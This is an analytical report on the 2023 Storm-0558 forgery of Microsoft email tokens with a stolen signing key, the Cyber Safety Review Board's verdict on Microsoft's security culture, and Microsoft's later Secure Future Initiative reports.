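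In July 2023, after its analysts had learned what to look for, Microsoft wrote that none of its systems sign enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so a token signed that way was "an obvious indicator" of the group's activity. A simple automatic alert for this mismatch might have exposed the first forged token that reached a government mailbox.

Nobody had built one, understandably, since engineers who believe a system rejects a certain kind of token have little reason to watch for such tokens getting through. But defence in depth, which Microsoft also promises for its AI models, is meant for cases where such a belief is wrong.

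### What the group took

Storm-0558 got into the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The organisations included American government bodies, four foreign government entities, three think tanks and four educational institutions. At least 391 of the personal accounts were in the United States. The people whose mail the group read included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Don Bacon, a congressman in the House Taiwan Caucus.

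The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The Board mentions thirteen compromised accounts there. If those were the only ones, the group took an average of about 4,600 emails from each. Some of the accounts belonged to staff preparing the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing that June, which suggests the group wanted information about the trip.

Microsoft initially spoke of about 25 organisations, and the Board's lower figure is the later count. The start date is less certain, as the Board gives 15 May 2023 but heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) explains that nobody can say because the logs went back only 30 days. According to Microsoft's analysis, the company first saw the earliest of the group's proxy servers on 9 March, but the group may have used that server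 for other work at first, so this does not show when it gained access to the mailboxes. 15 May is best read as the earliest date for which there is evidence.

With the key and the flaw together, Storm-0558 could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world, so the number of victims reflects the group's restraint more than Microsoft's defences. Microsoft told the Board it thinks the group chose its targets sparingly, weighing what it wanted against the chance of discovery.

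The key may also have worked beyond email. Shir Tamari, head of research at the cloud security company Wiz, argued in July 2023 that a thief could have used it on SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams, and on customers' own applications that accept Microsoft accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Steals Microsoft Signing Key, Spies on US Government*. Microsoft said it was confident, based on extensive analysis of its logs, that the group had accessed only Exchange Online. This doesn't contradict Tamari, whose claim was about what the key could do. The Board accepted that the group could have reached other applications if it had chosen to.

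### How the State Department noticed

On 15 June 2023 the State Department's security team noticed anomalies in access to its mail. The next day a custom rule, which the team called "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts.

The team had built its alerts from three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. It had listed the applications that accessed the department's mailboxes and worked out their normal behavior so that software could flag any departure from it. The Big Yellow Taxi alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged that Friday could have been normal. The analysts rated it a moderate event but investigated anyway, and contacted Microsoft the same day, at the start of a holiday weekend.

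The rule ran on the MailItemsAccessed log, which the State Department could see because it paid for G5, a premium government licence. The Board found that few if any other victims had one. Even with the licence, few organisations examined this very large log in detail, and a small one would struggle to. According to BTW Media, CISA and the FBI said they knew of no other log event that would have revealed the intrusion. If the department had spent less on the licence or its analysts, the group might have gone on reading email for much longer.

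The Commerce Department had no such licence. Microsoft told it on 23 June that it was a victim, and at first reported that the group had taken data on 21 June. Logs that Microsoft supplied later showed access from 6 June. Microsoft switched on the better logging for Commerce, but only from that point on, because it had not collected the earlier records for customers without the licence. It did have some information from logs that its own teams used, and it shared part of this. Commerce was never able to make a complete assessment of what it had lost. British investigators had the same difficulty in checking what Microsoft told them. (Microsoft has since opened this kind of log to all its customers.)

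Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later told a House committee that the State Department's team deserved a medal for spotting the intrusion before his company did, according to The Stack's *Microsoft's President grilled over multiple security failures, defends controversial "Recall" handling*. Microsoft learned of the theft from this customer even though it controlled the key, the flawed software and the fullest set of logs.

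### From the alert to the key

Microsoft took another ten days to work out what had happened. It first assumed that the group had infected victims' devices and stolen genuine tokens from them. This was a sensible guess, since Storm-0558 had a history of stealing tokens, but it misled investigators. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, especially iPhones and other Apple devices.

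Microsoft's analysts then found that the credentials in use at Exchange Online matched no token in the enterprise login system's logs, so somebody other than Microsoft had to be making them. They first suspected a stolen enterprise key, but on 26 June they discovered that the stolen key was the consumer key from 2016. Microsoft investigated through the night and gave the incident its highest urgency rating on 27 June. Meanwhile, between 21 and 24 June, the group had got into six more State Department accounts. The alert had exposed the intrusion, but ending it required Microsoft to make its services stop trusting the key.

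Published accounts give conflicting dates for when Microsoft invalidated the stolen key. The Board's timeline puts this on 24 June, two days before Microsoft learned that the group was using the key. BTW Media, drawing on Microsoft's chronology, gives a sequence that fits the other events better. In that sequence, Microsoft closed the renewal flaw on 26 June and stopped Outlook Web Access from accepting tokens signed with the stolen key on 27 June. It finished replacing the key on 29 June and blocked the remaining tokens for affected consumers on 3 July.

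The group then tried to make new tokens, failed, and turned to phishing for the same mailboxes. This is fairly good evidence that it had no second working key at that point, since it would probably have used one.

The stolen key also helped Microsoft identify victims. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with that key, so every signature made with it came from the intruders. Microsoft could therefore give an exact number of affected accounts, even though it couldn't say how the intruders had obtained the key.

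### How the group got the key

Microsoft assigned a team to each of its 46 hypotheses about the theft. Each team had to try to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. Microsoft also began scanning its network for stray copies of the key. When the Board finished its report in March 2024, none of this work had shown how or when Storm-0558 got the key.

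Microsoft's leading hypothesis is that operational errors let the key pass from the isolated environment that houses its signing system to a debugging environment on the ordinary corporate network, and that the group then reached it through an engineer's account. Staff in the signing environment face background checks, use dedicated accounts and secure workstations, and get access only when they need it. Engineers use the debugging environment to investigate faults. In September 2023 Microsoft had offered a more specific version involving a crash dump (a snapshot of a program's memory, saved when the program fails). It corrected that version six months later because it had found no crash dump that contained the key.

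The correction does not rule out the general hypothesis, and parts of it are plausible. Microsoft's policy was to keep keys in the isolated environment, but it admitted in the correction that it had not previously prohibited staff from moving crash dumps out, and that its ongoing investigations had found limitations in the tools that scan for stray credentials. A leak of this sort could have happened without anyone breaking a rule, but Microsoft has no direct evidence that it did.

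Part of the reason is that Microsoft had not kept the logs. The company said so in September 2023, citing its retention policies, and the Board found that it had no logs or other forensic data to determine how or when the theft took place. Microsoft also said it had found no sign of a break-in to its identity system, but without the relevant records, that is weak evidence that there was no break-in.

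The theft could therefore have happened at almost any time between the key's creation in 2016 and the spring of 2023. The group may also have taken other keys or sensitive data, which the Board treats as unresolved. Microsoft revoked all previously active consumer keys and issued new ones from better-protected systems, so any other stolen consumer keys are now useless. It also believes that its hardening work, some of which predates the discovery, blocks the routes the group could have used. That may be right, but Microsoft is judging this work against a list of suspected routes, and the real one may not be on it.

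### The engineer's account in 2021

The engineer's account in Microsoft's hypothesis is the one Storm-0558 took over through Microsoft's purchase of Affirmed Networks. Microsoft believes the group chose the engineer in advance for their experience with 5G and advanced networking.

While it had access, the group opened a variety of documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. Microsoft believes the group was looking for information about identity systems and how Azure services are managed, and that it obtained sensitive authentication and identity data.

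Microsoft thinks this intrusion was probably connected to the one in 2023, mainly because it knows of no other time Storm-0558 got into its network. According to the Board, Microsoft has no direct evidence of a link.

Circumstantial evidence supports the theory. The same group had access to the relevant company and was reading about the relevant subject, and Microsoft says the account the group controlled could reach the debugging environment. The mail system did not adopt the common list until 2022, which helps explain the two-year gap before the key turned up in use.

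However, this group routinely looks for authentication secrets. Researchers have linked it to the 2009 attack on Google and others, and to the 2011 theft of secrets behind RSA's SecurID login codes, so its interest in identity documents in 2021 would not be surprising even if it had got the key some other way. "The only other known intrusion" is also only the one that Microsoft detected, and Microsoft may have missed others, since it failed to notice the theft of its signing key.

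Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, and the group's access to the corporate network began in April. If the theory is right, keeping to that plan would have meant that the group stole a key that no longer worked.

### The possibility of a malicious insider

Microsoft's insider threat investigation found no evidence that a malicious insider took part in the 2023 intrusion, and the company told the Board that it still considered insider involvement unlikely. The Board reported this without describing any inquiry of its own into the possibility.

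Microsoft is probably right. Storm-0558 has spent over twenty years breaking into organisations from outside, and it had already broken into Microsoft once. Nothing in the public account of the intrusion would have required an insider's help.

But the investigation's finding of "no evidence" of an insider lowers the probability of insider theft only somewhat. To rule it out, investigators would want to know who handled the key in each year from its creation in 2016, and Microsoft has no records that show how or when the key was taken. The investigation could still have found other signs, such as unexplained contacts or money, and apparently it did not.

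### What has emerged since 2024

No public explanation of the theft has appeared since the Board's report. At a House hearing in June 2024, committee members repeatedly stressed that neither the public nor the government knew how the group had obtained the key or why the key was still active in 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *TRANSCRIPT*. The second point is surprising because the Board had explained at length how Microsoft stopped rotating its keys, so the members may have meant that they had not heard a good justification. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, called Microsoft's explanations on that point "not comforting" in substance, in an opening statement published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2024).

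Microsoft has not changed its account of the investigation since correcting it in March 2024. In August 2024 it added a note to its technical analysis, but only to record that it now calls the group Antique Typhoon. Wiz's entry on the incident, online in June 2026, says that the debugging server "may have" contained the crash dump, but Microsoft has found no evidence that it did. An undated BTW Media analysis, online in July 2026, treats the route as unresolved.

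Microsoft may never be able to explain how the intruders stole the key, because the logs that would have shown it no longer exist. Unless a stray copy of the key turns up somewhere in Microsoft's network, the intruders remain the people best placed to explain the theft.

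## What the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded and how well its case holds

The Cyber Safety Review Board could establish from briefings and documents how old the stolen key was and which check the mail software lacked. Its conclusion that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" is harder to prove, because the Board had to infer it from what Microsoft did before, during and after the intrusion.

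### The seven grounds

The Board gave seven reasons for its verdict:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that let the intrusion succeed.
2. Microsoft did not notice the loss of its signing key and learned of the intrusion from a customer.
3. Other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. In 2021 Microsoft let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a laptop to its corporate network without detecting that intruders had compromised it.
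5. Microsoft left inaccurate public statements about the intrusion uncorrected for months.
6. A different state-backed group got into Microsoft's corporate email, as the company disclosed in January 2024.
7. National security and the economy depend so heavily on Microsoft's products that the company must meet the highest standards.

The world's dependence on Microsoft explains why the Board held a company with more than a billion customers to such a high standard, but it is not evidence of a bad culture. The same lapses at a small software firm might have received a milder description. The Board cited the 2024 intrusion as a sign that Microsoft's weaknesses had persisted after the events of 2023, but it had no remit to investigate that intrusion, so the example adds little that the Board had established itself.

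The Board's point about the laptop is also fairly modest. Microsoft told the Board that it checks the companies it buys for intruders "where applicable", depending on the risk and the terms of the deal, and that its internal auditors may inspect them afterwards. Storm-0558 got into the corporate network about a year after the purchase closed, so Microsoft had time to look. The Board says the episode highlights gaps in these checks and raises questions about how robust they are. That seems fair, although any large buyer could miss one laptop.

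Most of the verdict therefore depends on the errors, the unnoticed theft, the comparison with other companies and the uncorrected statements.

### Eight controls that might have changed the outcome

The Board argues that the errors were avoidable by considering what would have happened without them. If the mail software had rejected consumer keys, Storm-0558 could have read personal accounts but not the mail of the State and Commerce Departments. If Microsoft had watched for tokens that did not match the way it makes them, it could probably have stopped or caught the group on its own.

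The Board also recommends eight mechanisms to all cloud companies. It says in a footnote that each would have helped prevent, limit or reveal the Exchange Online intrusion.

| Control | What it does | Likely effect in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stateful tokens | The company records every token it issues and rejects all others | Prevents it: Microsoft's mail service turns the forgeries away |
| Frequent automatic key rotation | A stolen key stops working within weeks | Prevents it, unless the thief has a fresh key |
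| A separate key for each customer | One key signs tokens for one customer only | Limits it to the customers whose keys the group stole |
| Bound tokens | A token works only for one session or request | Little effect on forged tokens |
| Common authentication libraries | All services check tokens with the same code | Depends on whether that code checks scope |
| Isolated key storage | Keys stay in separate systems that release them as rarely as possible | Probably prevents the theft |
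| Linkable tokens | Customers' logs show which tokens came from the same login | Helps victims trace the intruders |
| Proprietary data in tokens | Genuine tokens carry data that outsiders don't expect | Reveals the forgeries, unless the forger copies the data |

The footnote slightly overstates its case, because a thief who holds the signing key can make tokens bound to his own session. The Board's main argument for bound tokens is that they would have saved victims and investigators the time they spent looking for stolen tokens. Common libraries could even have made matters worse, because Microsoft's lacked the scope check. If every service had relied on them, every service would have had the flaw, although engineers could then have fixed it in one place.

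The other six are sound, as far as anyone can tell without knowing how the key got out. The Board notes that each of the eight is used by at least one major cloud company, which shows that they are feasible but not that any one company uses them all.

### What Google, Amazon and Oracle did differently

An investigator could write a list like this after almost any break-in. The Board's criticism is stronger because it found that other companies had acted on the same danger years earlier. The attackers who broke into Google in 2009 wanted to know where it kept the source code for its login system, which engineers worked on it and how it managed its keys. The Board says that all the other major cloud companies have since worked to protect their systems against thieves of this kind, and gives three examples:

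- Google rebuilt its login system to rely on stateful tokens as far as possible. It also automated key rotation where it could and shortened the life of the tokens that it does not record.
- Amazon Web Services gives each customer separate keys for each user or role, and derives narrower signing keys from them. Each signed request authorises one specific action, so an eavesdropper who copies it can at most repeat that action.
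- Oracle requires each customer to have its own pair of keys, which signs every request that the customer sends.

The Board's footnotes credit each of these descriptions to a meeting with the company concerned, so Microsoft's competitors were describing their own strengths. The Board doesn't say that it tested their claims. The Amazon and Oracle examples also concern signed requests to cloud services, which is a different task from keeping a Hotmail user logged in through a browser. Google is the closest peer, but it had learned from being attacked itself.

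A comparison within Microsoft, which doesn't depend on rivals' accounts, is more convincing than any of these. Microsoft had automated key rotation for its business customers and meant to do the same for consumers, so it had already decided that the control was worth having, and its engineers knew how to build it.

### The blog post of 6 September 2023

Microsoft published two posts about the intrusion in July 2023. Outside researchers found gaps in them, and CISA wanted Microsoft to be clearer about what else the stolen key could access. On 6 September Microsoft published a third post explaining how the key had got out.

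Microsoft wrote that its investigation had found that the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and left behind a crash dump. By its account, a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of events) let the key into the dump, which was then moved to the debugging environment, where the engineer's account that Storm-0558 controlled could reach it. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft and called this sequence the "most probable mechanism". It said that its technical investigation had concluded.

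Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key. According to the Board, the company had only theorised that such a leak was technically feasible. Readers of the post could not have known this, because Microsoft's caveat about logs covered only the last step, while the earlier steps read as established facts.

Microsoft realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate, and told the Board so in November 2023. It said it was considering an update but had not decided on one. Early in the review, it had told the Board that it believed the errors were "not material". When the Board asked again in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. It said it would keep assessing the post, including whether to update it, when the investigation was complete. On 5 March 2024, after further questions, it said an update would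 come in the near future. Microsoft published the update on 12 March, more than six months after the original and eight days before the date on the Board's report. The Board notes that Microsoft still did not withdraw the crash dump theory as a likely cause.

Brad Smith had to explain the delay to the House Committee on Homeland Security that June. According to the hearing record, *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025), he said this part of the Board's report had surprised him most. When he asked his staff about it, they told him the hypothesis about the cause had changed, but not in a way that gave anyone useful information to act on. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, did not accept this answer, and Smith said he had raised the same objection inside the company. He later told another member that Microsoft had updated the post four times, which was "at least one time too few".

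His staff were partly right. Microsoft had already revoked the key and customers had no patch to install, so the cause didn't change what they had to do immediately. But it could affect what they chose to keep on Microsoft's servers. The Board argues that losing a key is far more serious when the company doesn't know how it happened, because it can't tell whether it has closed the gap. A government department that read the September post would have believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the gap, so the Board is right that this was material.

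The Board's account does not suggest that Microsoft meant to deceive anyone in September. Microsoft presented a guess as a finding, then left the post uncorrected after it knew of the error. It corrected the post only after the Board, which also knew of the error, had asked about it repeatedly. Without the review, customers might have believed its original explanation for much longer.

Microsoft told the Board the truth in an interview while it left a different account in its public post. Its answers to someone who can ask follow-up questions therefore deserve more trust than its posts. A reader can reasonably ask of any later claim, whether about email or AI models, if somebody observed the thing or the company inferred it, and if anyone outside would learn of a mistake. As far as the public knows, nobody with the Board's access is asking these questions about Microsoft's model weights.

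### From errors to a culture

The Board concedes that any one of the failings might be understandable on its own, but argues that together they point to a culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". Its main examples are Microsoft's decisions to stop rotating consumer keys altogether after the 2021 outage, not to prioritize an automatic replacement, and not to rebuild its older login systems, even though the attacks on Google in 2009 and on RSA in 2011 had shown what thieves like these were after.

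One intrusion is a small sample from which to judge a company of about 226,000 people. The failings do span several years and several teams, including those that maintained the code libraries, ran the consumer keys, built the mail system and wrote the public statements, so bad luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the Board found these failings by working backwards from a break-in, a method that rarely turns up occasions when a team put security first. The Board also gives no figures for Microsoft's security spending and doesn't discuss what managers rewarded, both of which would be useful evidence about the company's priorities.

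At the hearing, Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, read out a former employee's remark from an article ProPublica had published that morning. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's record, the employee said that Microsoft promoted people for releasing new products, not for fixing security bugs. Smith said he had not yet read the article. This is one critic's remark, but it is more direct evidence about Microsoft's culture than the age of a key is.

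Most of the Board's criticism does not depend on hindsight, because it mostly blames Microsoft for not finishing what the company's own engineers had already thought of. Before the intrusion, Microsoft had planned to retire the key, had automated rotation elsewhere and had documented the need for a scope check. Hindsight does weaken the complaint that Microsoft had no alarm for forged tokens, since its engineers assumed that the software already rejected them.

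It is less clear which priorities Microsoft put ahead of security. The Board worries about "financial or other go-to-market factors", and says that Microsoft has drifted from the principle in a 2002 email by Bill Gates, then its head, which told staff to choose security over new features. The validation flaw fits this explanation, because it began when Microsoft gave customers the single list of keys they had asked for. The decision to stop rotating keys doesn't, because Microsoft made it after an outage, presumably to avoid another. In that case, Microsoft seems to have put reliability ahead of security and then left a temporary fix in place, as organizations often do.

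Smith offered the committee a third explanation. When asked, he said Microsoft had not drifted from the Gates email, and that the bigger mistake was that after it had hired so many security experts, everyone else could think the experts alone would do the job. This fits the validation flaw well, since the mail developers left out a check they assumed the libraries performed. It also describes a poor security culture, so Smith rejected the Board's account of Microsoft's history but largely conceded its conclusion.

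The Board's evidence is strongest for the part of Microsoft it examined, the login systems and the people responsible for them, and "inadequate" is a fair description of that part. The Board also applies the word to the whole company, relying on the handling of the blog post and on an intrusion it did not investigate. This wider claim is plausible but less well supported.

### The inquiry's sources and members

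Half of the 20 organisations that spoke to the Board were government bodies or offices. The others were Microsoft and nine other companies, most of which sell cloud services or security products. All of them took part voluntarily. Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, pointed out at the hearing that the Board could only get what people chose to give it.

The Board depended on voluntary cooperation, but the damaging details that came from Microsoft are probably true, because companies seldom invent embarrassing facts about themselves. Voluntary cooperation is a bigger weakness where the Board had to rely on a reassuring answer. For example, it simply repeated Microsoft's finding that there was no evidence of a malicious insider. Readers also can't check everything, because dozens of footnotes give the source only as "Anonymized".

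When Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, raised the subject of rivals at the hearing, Smith confirmed that Microsoft had no seat on the Board and that competitors did. He called it "probably a mistake" to appoint people who work for competitors of a company under review, though he said he was less concerned about how the process had worked in this case. Magaziner then said for the record that the competitors had been recused from the findings, the final report and the recommendations. The list of members who took part in the review supports him, since nobody on it worked for a rival cloud company. The four private members came from a bank, a think tank, a non-profit security organisation and Verizon.

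The recusals don't remove the rivals' influence on the comparison of controls, because the rivals supplied that evidence as witnesses. Greene asked whether the Board had shown Microsoft what its competitors said about their own practices. Smith said he didn't believe so but could be wrong. If he was right, Microsoft had no chance to dispute the claims before the Board published them. Microsoft could have disputed them afterwards, but Smith didn't try to at the hearing.

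The Board had also completed too few reviews for outsiders to tell whether it is generally harsh or lenient. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Releases Report on Microsoft Online Exchange Incident* describes this one as the Board's third.

### What the Board recommended

The Board made 25 recommendations. By Microsoft's count, four concern the company alone and twelve concern cloud companies in general. The rest mostly concern the government. A few of the 25 matter for judging Microsoft's later claims.

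The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and board of directors publish a plan for fundamental security reforms, with specific timelines, and hold leaders at all levels accountable for it. The dates matter most because outsiders can see when a company misses one.

The Board says Microsoft should "consider" telling its teams to give new features lower priority until it has made substantial security improvements. Microsoft could satisfy this by considering the idea and deciding against it. The Board is firmer in the next sentence, where it says Microsoft should assess and address security risks before it releases any new feature.

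The Board says cloud companies should keep signing keys in separate systems and, where feasible, in hardware security modules, which are devices that sign data without releasing the key. It accepts that this hardware may not handle the largest workloads, but thinks keys should still be released as rarely as possible.

The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to the systems that hold private keys, and to the keys themselves, and continuously analyse the logs for unauthorised activity by insiders as well as outsiders. It said they should keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, and some valuable kinds of log for ten years or more. If this had been done for the stolen key, investigators would have had a record going back to 2016. This is the Board's most useful recommendation on insiders because it doesn't require anyone to decide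 in advance whom to distrust.

The Board said cloud companies should state publicly what they do and don't know about an incident and promptly correct significant errors. It plainly had Microsoft's September post in mind.

The Board also wanted CISA to ask the major cloud companies every year which of the recommended controls they use and to publish the answers, naming any company that refused to reply.

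### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft did not contest the report. In his written testimony, *Microsoft’s Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. He apologised to those affected and told the committee that Microsoft would carry out all 16 recommendations that applied to it, along with 18 further objectives of its own.

Smith was less accommodating on some of the details. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) describes him as accepting responsibility at times while deflecting criticism. When Bennie Thompson pointed out that the State Department had found the intrusion, Smith replied, "That's the way it should work." He argued that nobody sees every part of a network, so different organisations will notice different things. Thompson answered that the government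 paid Microsoft to find the culprits.

Smith answered an easier criticism than the one the Board made. He is right that customers will sometimes notice an intrusion first, but the Board criticized Microsoft for failing to notice the loss of its own key, which no customer could have noticed.

In the company's defence, Smith also wrote that attackers had targeted resources on Microsoft's network more than 80 million times in the eighteen months that included the Chinese and Russian intrusions. He called Microsoft's efforts to stop them "both successful and yet not good enough". The number of attempts is weak evidence of how well Microsoft protected its network, since many of them were probably automated and crude, and Microsoft can count only the successful intrusions that somebody has found.

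Smith was more concrete about accountability. The day before the hearing, Microsoft's directors had decided that one-third of the individual performance part of the annual bonus for its 16 most senior executives would depend on cybersecurity alone. An outside party would independently assess progress for the directors. Magaziner asked how large the individual part was. Smith guessed 15 to 20 per cent of cash pay, and much less if shares were included. On that guess, security would decide about 5 to 7 per cent of an executive's cash pay. Magaziner also noted that a company would find it hard to reclaim a cash bonus if a lapse came to light years later. Every other employee would have to discuss their security work at their twice-yearly review, but no fixed share of their pay would depend on it.

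Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked whether Microsoft was holding back products while it improved security. Smith said it had moved people to security work, so other things might have slowed down or stopped. He named no delayed product in that answer and said he was not aware of any change to revenue forecasts. That doesn't prove Microsoft ignored the board's recommendation, but a serious pause in new features would probably have cost it some revenue.

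On the recommendation for a public plan, Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Smith whether Microsoft would publish deadlines for its reforms. Smith said yes, but added that Microsoft had invited CISA to its headquarters to see the details and that the two would need to work out how much to publish, because Moscow could read anything Americans could. That concern is fair for a list of unrepaired weaknesses but much weaker for dates. If Microsoft kept the dates private, only the company and the officials it chose to brief would know when it had missed one.

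## What Microsoft reports about its Secure Future Initiative

Nearly everything the public knows about the Secure Future Initiative comes from Microsoft, so the figures are limited as evidence. Readers can still learn a good deal by comparing the four progress reports Microsoft has published.

### From three aims to 28 objectives

SFI began as a smaller programme. Brad Smith announced it on 2 November 2023 in Microsoft's *A new world of security* (2023) as a response to the growing speed, scale and sophistication of cyberattacks. The same day, Microsoft (2023) published an internal email from Charlie Bell, who ran its security business, and two other executives. They told staff that the programme aimed to write safer software using automation and AI, strengthen identity systems, and halve the time Microsoft takes to deal with flaws in its cloud.

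The email did not mention Storm-0558, although Microsoft had discovered the theft of its signing key four months earlier. It credited earlier work with creating "an embedded security culture across our company", a view the Board contradicted the following spring. But Microsoft did promise to fix what had gone wrong by moving signing keys into hardware security modules, keeping them encrypted even while in use, and rotating them automatically with "no potential for human access".

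On 3 May 2024, a month after the Board's report came out, Bell expanded the programme in Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024). He cited the Board's findings and the separate intrusion that Microsoft had disclosed in January. The three aims became six pillars with 28 objectives between them:

- Identities and secrets (7 objectives): logins, signing keys, and the passwords that programs use with one another.
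- Tenants and production systems (6): a tenant is one organisation's separate space in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft has a great many of its own.
- Networks (3).
- Engineering systems (5): source code and the machinery that turns it into products.
- Monitoring and detection (4): inventories, logs and alarms.
- Response and remediation (3): fixing flaws and telling customers about them.

Eighteen of the 28 objectives contained the figure "100%". For example, Microsoft was going to protect 100% of user accounts with phishing-resistant login and retain 100% of security logs for at least two years. This made these objectives easy to check in principle, but Bell did not attach a date to any of them.

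### Deputy security chiefs, staff reviews and bonuses

Microsoft also changed who is responsible for security by appointing deputies to its chief information security officer, the executive in charge of the company's own defences. Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) lists deputies for 13 areas, including Azure, gaming, government and artificial intelligence. The deputies form a Cybersecurity Governance Council. Senior leaders review SFI every week, and the board of directors gets an update each quarter. In November 2025 Microsoft added deputies for suppliers, for business functions such as finance, and for European cybersecurity law, according to its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025).

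A deputy for an engineering division reports into that division. This makes sense because someone inside Azure hears about problems early and can get engineers to fix them. But the person who may want to delay a product then works for the people who want to release it. The council also reports risks to the chief information security officer, which helps, though Microsoft doesn't explain who prevails if the two disagree.

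In *Prioritizing security above all else*, a memo to all staff in May 2024, Nadella told anyone who had to choose between security and another priority to "do security", even if this delayed new features. Security became part of every employee's performance review in the fiscal year that began that July. Part of senior leaders' pay now depends on it too, although Smith told Congress he estimated this part at only a few per cent of their cash pay.

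Microsoft's evidence that its culture has changed is thin. *Securing our future* (April 2025) reported that 99% of employees had completed two basic security courses, but completion rates for compulsory courses mostly measure how well managers follow up with staff. In November the company added that "engineering sentiment around security" had risen nine points since early 2024, without giving the question or the starting score. It would be more useful to know how many releases Microsoft delayed for security reasons in a year, or whether it promotes people who fix old flaws. Information about promotions would also address the former employee's complaint that came up at the House hearing.

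### Four reports and the number of finished objectives

The first report, in September 2024, did not sort the objectives by how close they were to completion. The next three did.

| Report | At target | Nearing completion | Significant progress | Total stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | none reported | 5 | 11 | 28 |
| November 2025 | none reported | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| July 2026 | 3 | 3 | 12 | not stated |

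The three categories together contained 16 objectives in April 2025, 17 in November and 18 the following July, so one more objective reached "significant progress" or better with each report. That is slow, though an objective can progress a lot within a category without changing the count.

On its July 2026 summary page, Microsoft does not name the three objectives that have reached their target. It also doesn't mention the remaining objectives, though it said in both 2025 reports that it was making progress on them. If there are still 28 objectives, ten remain outside the three categories more than two years after Bell announced the objectives.

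The initiative may no longer have 28 objectives. Microsoft's online documentation lists progress on each objective as of November 2025, and that list has 29 rows. The extra row, about putting cloud resources behind a new kind of network barrier, was not a separate objective in 2024. Microsoft warns on the same page that objectives "might shift over time". Changing them is sensible because threats change, but readers need to know the total amount of work to judge what share is finished.

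Microsoft has also removed "100%" from every objective in the documentation. In September 2024, it defined a complete standard as one with 100% adoption but, to its credit, admitted that in many cases it would never reach that level because the amount of work keeps changing. In its July 2026 summary, Microsoft reports only that three objectives have reached their "target state", which can be lower than 100%.

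The gaps between the reports were seven, seven and eight months, so at that pace a fifth would appear in early 2027.

### Keys, tokens, logs and staff access

In May 2024, Microsoft also published a table matching SFI's objectives to the Board's recommendations (Microsoft, 2024). Some objectives match closely enough that a reader can compare the Board's request with Microsoft's later reports.

| Subject | What the Board wanted | What Microsoft has reported |
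|---|---|---|
| Signing keys | Isolated storage, in hardware where feasible, and frequent automatic rotation | Finished for access tokens in the public and US government clouds (September 2024) |
| Token checks | Common libraries and a record of every token issued | Libraries check over 94% of Entra tokens; no figure for the record (November 2025) |
| Logs | All access to keys, kept until two years after a key expires | Two years for identity systems (September 2024); 72% of services on the standard format (November 2025) |
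| Insiders | Constant analysis of logs for misuse by staff as well as outsiders | Alerts on any interaction with the signing-key systems (September 2024) |

Microsoft has done the most work on signing keys. In September 2024 it reported that the access-token keys for its consumer and enterprise login systems were in hardware security modules and rotated automatically. If so, Microsoft can no longer leave a consumer key in service for years to avoid the risk of rotating it by hand. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*, Joy Chik, Microsoft's president of identity and network access, said that moving both systems to the same token system lets the company harden them at the same time. Asked why this hadn't happened sooner, she said that Microsoft had given priority to the commercial side, which is close to what the Board had found.

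Microsoft then moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which shield data while the processor is using it. By November 2025 it had done the same for about 95% of the machines that sign Entra tokens. It also restricted access to crash dumps from its production systems, which closes the route it had once thought Storm-0558 most likely used to steal the signing key. In April 2025 it described its work on signing keys as protection against the methods it suspects Storm-0558 used.

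Progress on checking tokens is harder to judge. Microsoft's standard libraries checked 73% of the Entra tokens for its own applications in September 2024, 90% the following April and more than 94% in November 2025. But the original objective was to use the libraries in 100% of applications, whereas Microsoft reports the share of tokens. A few busy products such as Outlook and Teams could account for most tokens, so dozens of little-used applications with their own checking code might hardly affect the figure. The mail software failed in 2023 because it did not check tokens properly, and a small application can have the same flaw.

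Microsoft is vaguest about stateful tokens, the control that would have stopped the 2023 forgeries. The full entry under that objective is "Standardized validation implemented, with high coverage for critical tokens," which again describes the validation libraries. Microsoft does not say whether it records the tokens it issues and rejects all others, which tokens it considers critical, or how high the coverage is. In 2024 it reported a way to detect forgeries by putting proprietary data into genuine tokens, but only a few services were using it then.

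Microsoft's two-year minimum for keeping logs is shorter than the Board recommended for keys and much shorter than the ten years it wanted for the most valuable records. Storm-0558 was in Microsoft's corporate network from April to August 2021, but the State Department did not raise the alarm about the 2023 intrusion until 16 June 2023. A two-year archive would by then have held logs from only the last two months of the group's time in the network. Rapid rotation makes short retention less serious for keys, because a key that expired long ago is useless to a thief. Old logs matter more for things that don't expire, such as source code. In November 2025 six of the seven main categories of log met Microsoft's minimum retention standard, and Microsoft did not name the seventh.

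Customers have gained more from the logging work. Microsoft opened Microsoft 365 audit logs to customers without a premium licence and doubled the default retention period from 90 to 180 days.

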